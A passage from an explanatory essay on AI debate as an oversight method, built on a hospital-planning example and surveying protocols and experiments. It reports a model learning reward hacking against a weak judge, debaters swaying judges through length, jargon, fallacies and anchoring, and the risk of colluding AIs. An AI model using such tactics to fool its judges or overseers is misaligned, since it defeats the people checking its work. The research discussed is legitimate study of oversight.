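3. Bob calculates ρ. If it exceeds the agreed limit, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, using the weights, and Alice has to split that one in the same way.
5. After *d* levels, the judge answers the remaining question. Alice wins if her answer matches.

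At each level, a false claim leads to a false sub-claim with probability at least 1/ρ, so a debate with d levels catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that minimum is 1 in 64, and 293 debates reduce the risk of missing the lie to about 1%. Each debate needs one human judgment, whereas checking every branch of an argument with 99 sub-claims per step would take 99³ = 970,299 judgments. However, the minimum falls quickly with depth, to less than one in a million per debate at ten levels.

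Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that only queries the judge can do much better. When every step has sensitivity at least ρ and the final questions are all different, the judge and an honest critic together need on the order of ρᵈ queries. Avoiding this limit would require knowing something about how human judgment works, beyond the answers it gives. The methods behind IP = PSPACE, for instance, would require someone to "read the code" of that judgment.

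Bob's strategy consists of a calculation and a random choice, so for a simple rule such as a majority vote, the hospital could replace the second AI with an ordinary program. This would also remove the risk that the two AIs collude.

### What would the hospital still have to specify?

The hospital would have to write the rule for combining sub-claims, including which ways of splitting a claim are valid. Under one possible rule, a ward's plan is good if most of the doctors' concerns about it have good answers. The hospital would also have to set the procedure, including the number of levels, the limit on ρ and the conditions under which a side loses. The doctor's answers supply the rest of the specification.

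The rule matters because the critic in Li and colleagues' protocol may only object that an argument is too sensitive or pick one of the planner's sub-claims. In a free debate, a critic could warn the doctors that the plan leaves an old maintenance account open for a month, even if no rule mentions accounts. In the protocol, the account comes up only if the agreed rule makes the planner include a sub-claim that covers it. A free debate can bring in more of the intended semantics, but it lacks the protocol's guarantee.

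These protocols define honest behavior. An honest planner gives the correct answer, splits it into sub-claims in a permitted way and answers each one correctly. This definition is much shorter than a script for planning a hospital move, because "correct" means whatever follows from the judge's answers under the agreed rule. So a planner that truthfully called a transfer dangerous would lose if the doctor acting as judge would approve the transfer.

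The hospital is protected even if the actual planner doesn't follow the honest strategy, as in the standard definition of malicious security. The honest strategy only shows that a good plan can pass.

The doctor's answers also have to be reliable enough for the chosen depth. Suppose a tired doctor answers 3% of questions wrong at random. An honest planner then loses 3% of its debates, while a liar caught once in 64 debates might lose about 4.5%. Telling the two apart with a 1% risk of error either way would take about 3,600 debates instead of 293. If the doctor's mistakes are predictable instead of random, the planner can give the answers that the doctor will accept.

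### Experiments with real judges

Irving and colleagues tested debate in 2018 with a weak classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. When two AI agents chose the pixels to support opposing answers, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Later tests used questions about written passages. In 2022, short debates did not help human judges. In 2023 and 2024, debates helped judges who couldn't see a passage that the debaters could quote, but results were mixed when judges and debaters had the same information.

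More recent experiments have examined judges who start with false beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19. Their accuracy on factual claims rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer. AI judges that imitated these people reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves.

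*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in all. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and each had one true and one false answer. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three short turns for each.

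| Judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The human gains from debate and the gain for GPT-5.2 were statistically significant, but the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 was not. Individual human judges still chose the false answer in more than 40% of debates, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Discussion among the human judges after a debate produced no further gain. In panels of copies of one AI model, judges who held a correct minority view gave it up more often than judges who held a wrong one. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

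Debaters can also win through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one debate about a detective story. In most debates, one side used a manipulative technique: extra length, jargon, logical fallacies, or an early claim designed to anchor the judge's opinion. These techniques moved verdicts toward the side using them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. The experiment may overstate the effect of typical manipulation, because the researchers kept only versions that had swayed at least one AI judge.

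Speaking order had a larger effect. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Instructing doctors to look for such evidence might help, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired five AI judges with stronger debaters on programming and logic problems with checkable answers. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs and made no difference in two. A single critique provided almost all the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. The critic helped where it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of summarizing them.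 This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs, but the hospital could measure both conditions before relying on a critic.

### Training with a fallible judge

Debate could also stop an AI from learning to fool its judge during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as its reward. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the researchers trained on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

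Debate worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critiques. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favored longer critiques. A 150-word limit stopped this, though they note that a short limit can also keep a critic from explaining a real flaw. They think that without restrictions on the debaters, training will usually end with one side exploiting the judge.

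*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for concern about even rare mistakes by the judge. In its model, the debaters don't know the judge's standard in advance and have to learn it from verdicts. For any constant *d* greater than 1, there are tasks that the debaters can learn with *d* mistakes if every verdict is right. If *k* verdicts are wrong, the number of mistakes on those tasks can grow in proportion to *d* × *k*. When a learner is shown answers instead of verdicts, *k* wrong answers add only about *k* mistakes, plus terms that grow more slowly. In some tasks, debaters can learn the standard by cooperating but not by opposing each other, so the debate that best exposes a bad plan may be a poor way to train the planner.

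### Can people divide a plan's value into small claims?

All these protocols need an argument that ends in questions a person can answer. Barnes and Christiano doubt that such an argument exists for many important decisions. An expert can be rightly 90% confident in an answer from experience, yet unable to write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. A senior nurse, for example, might know from the roster that the night shift will not cope. An AI critic with equally good instincts would still have to turn them into claims the judge can assess, and it might lose to a planner whose argument is easier to follow.

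Some judgments are easy to divide but too sensitive for the protocols that tolerate hidden flaws. The claim that none of the 400 patients will be in danger is true only if every patient is safe, so its ρ is 400. With a limit of 4, the protocol would reject this claim even if the plan were perfect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might send precise claims to a proof checker and use debate only for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. The hospital could use a proof checker for clashes over the lifts, but whether a frail patient can safely travel at night would remain a matter of judgment.
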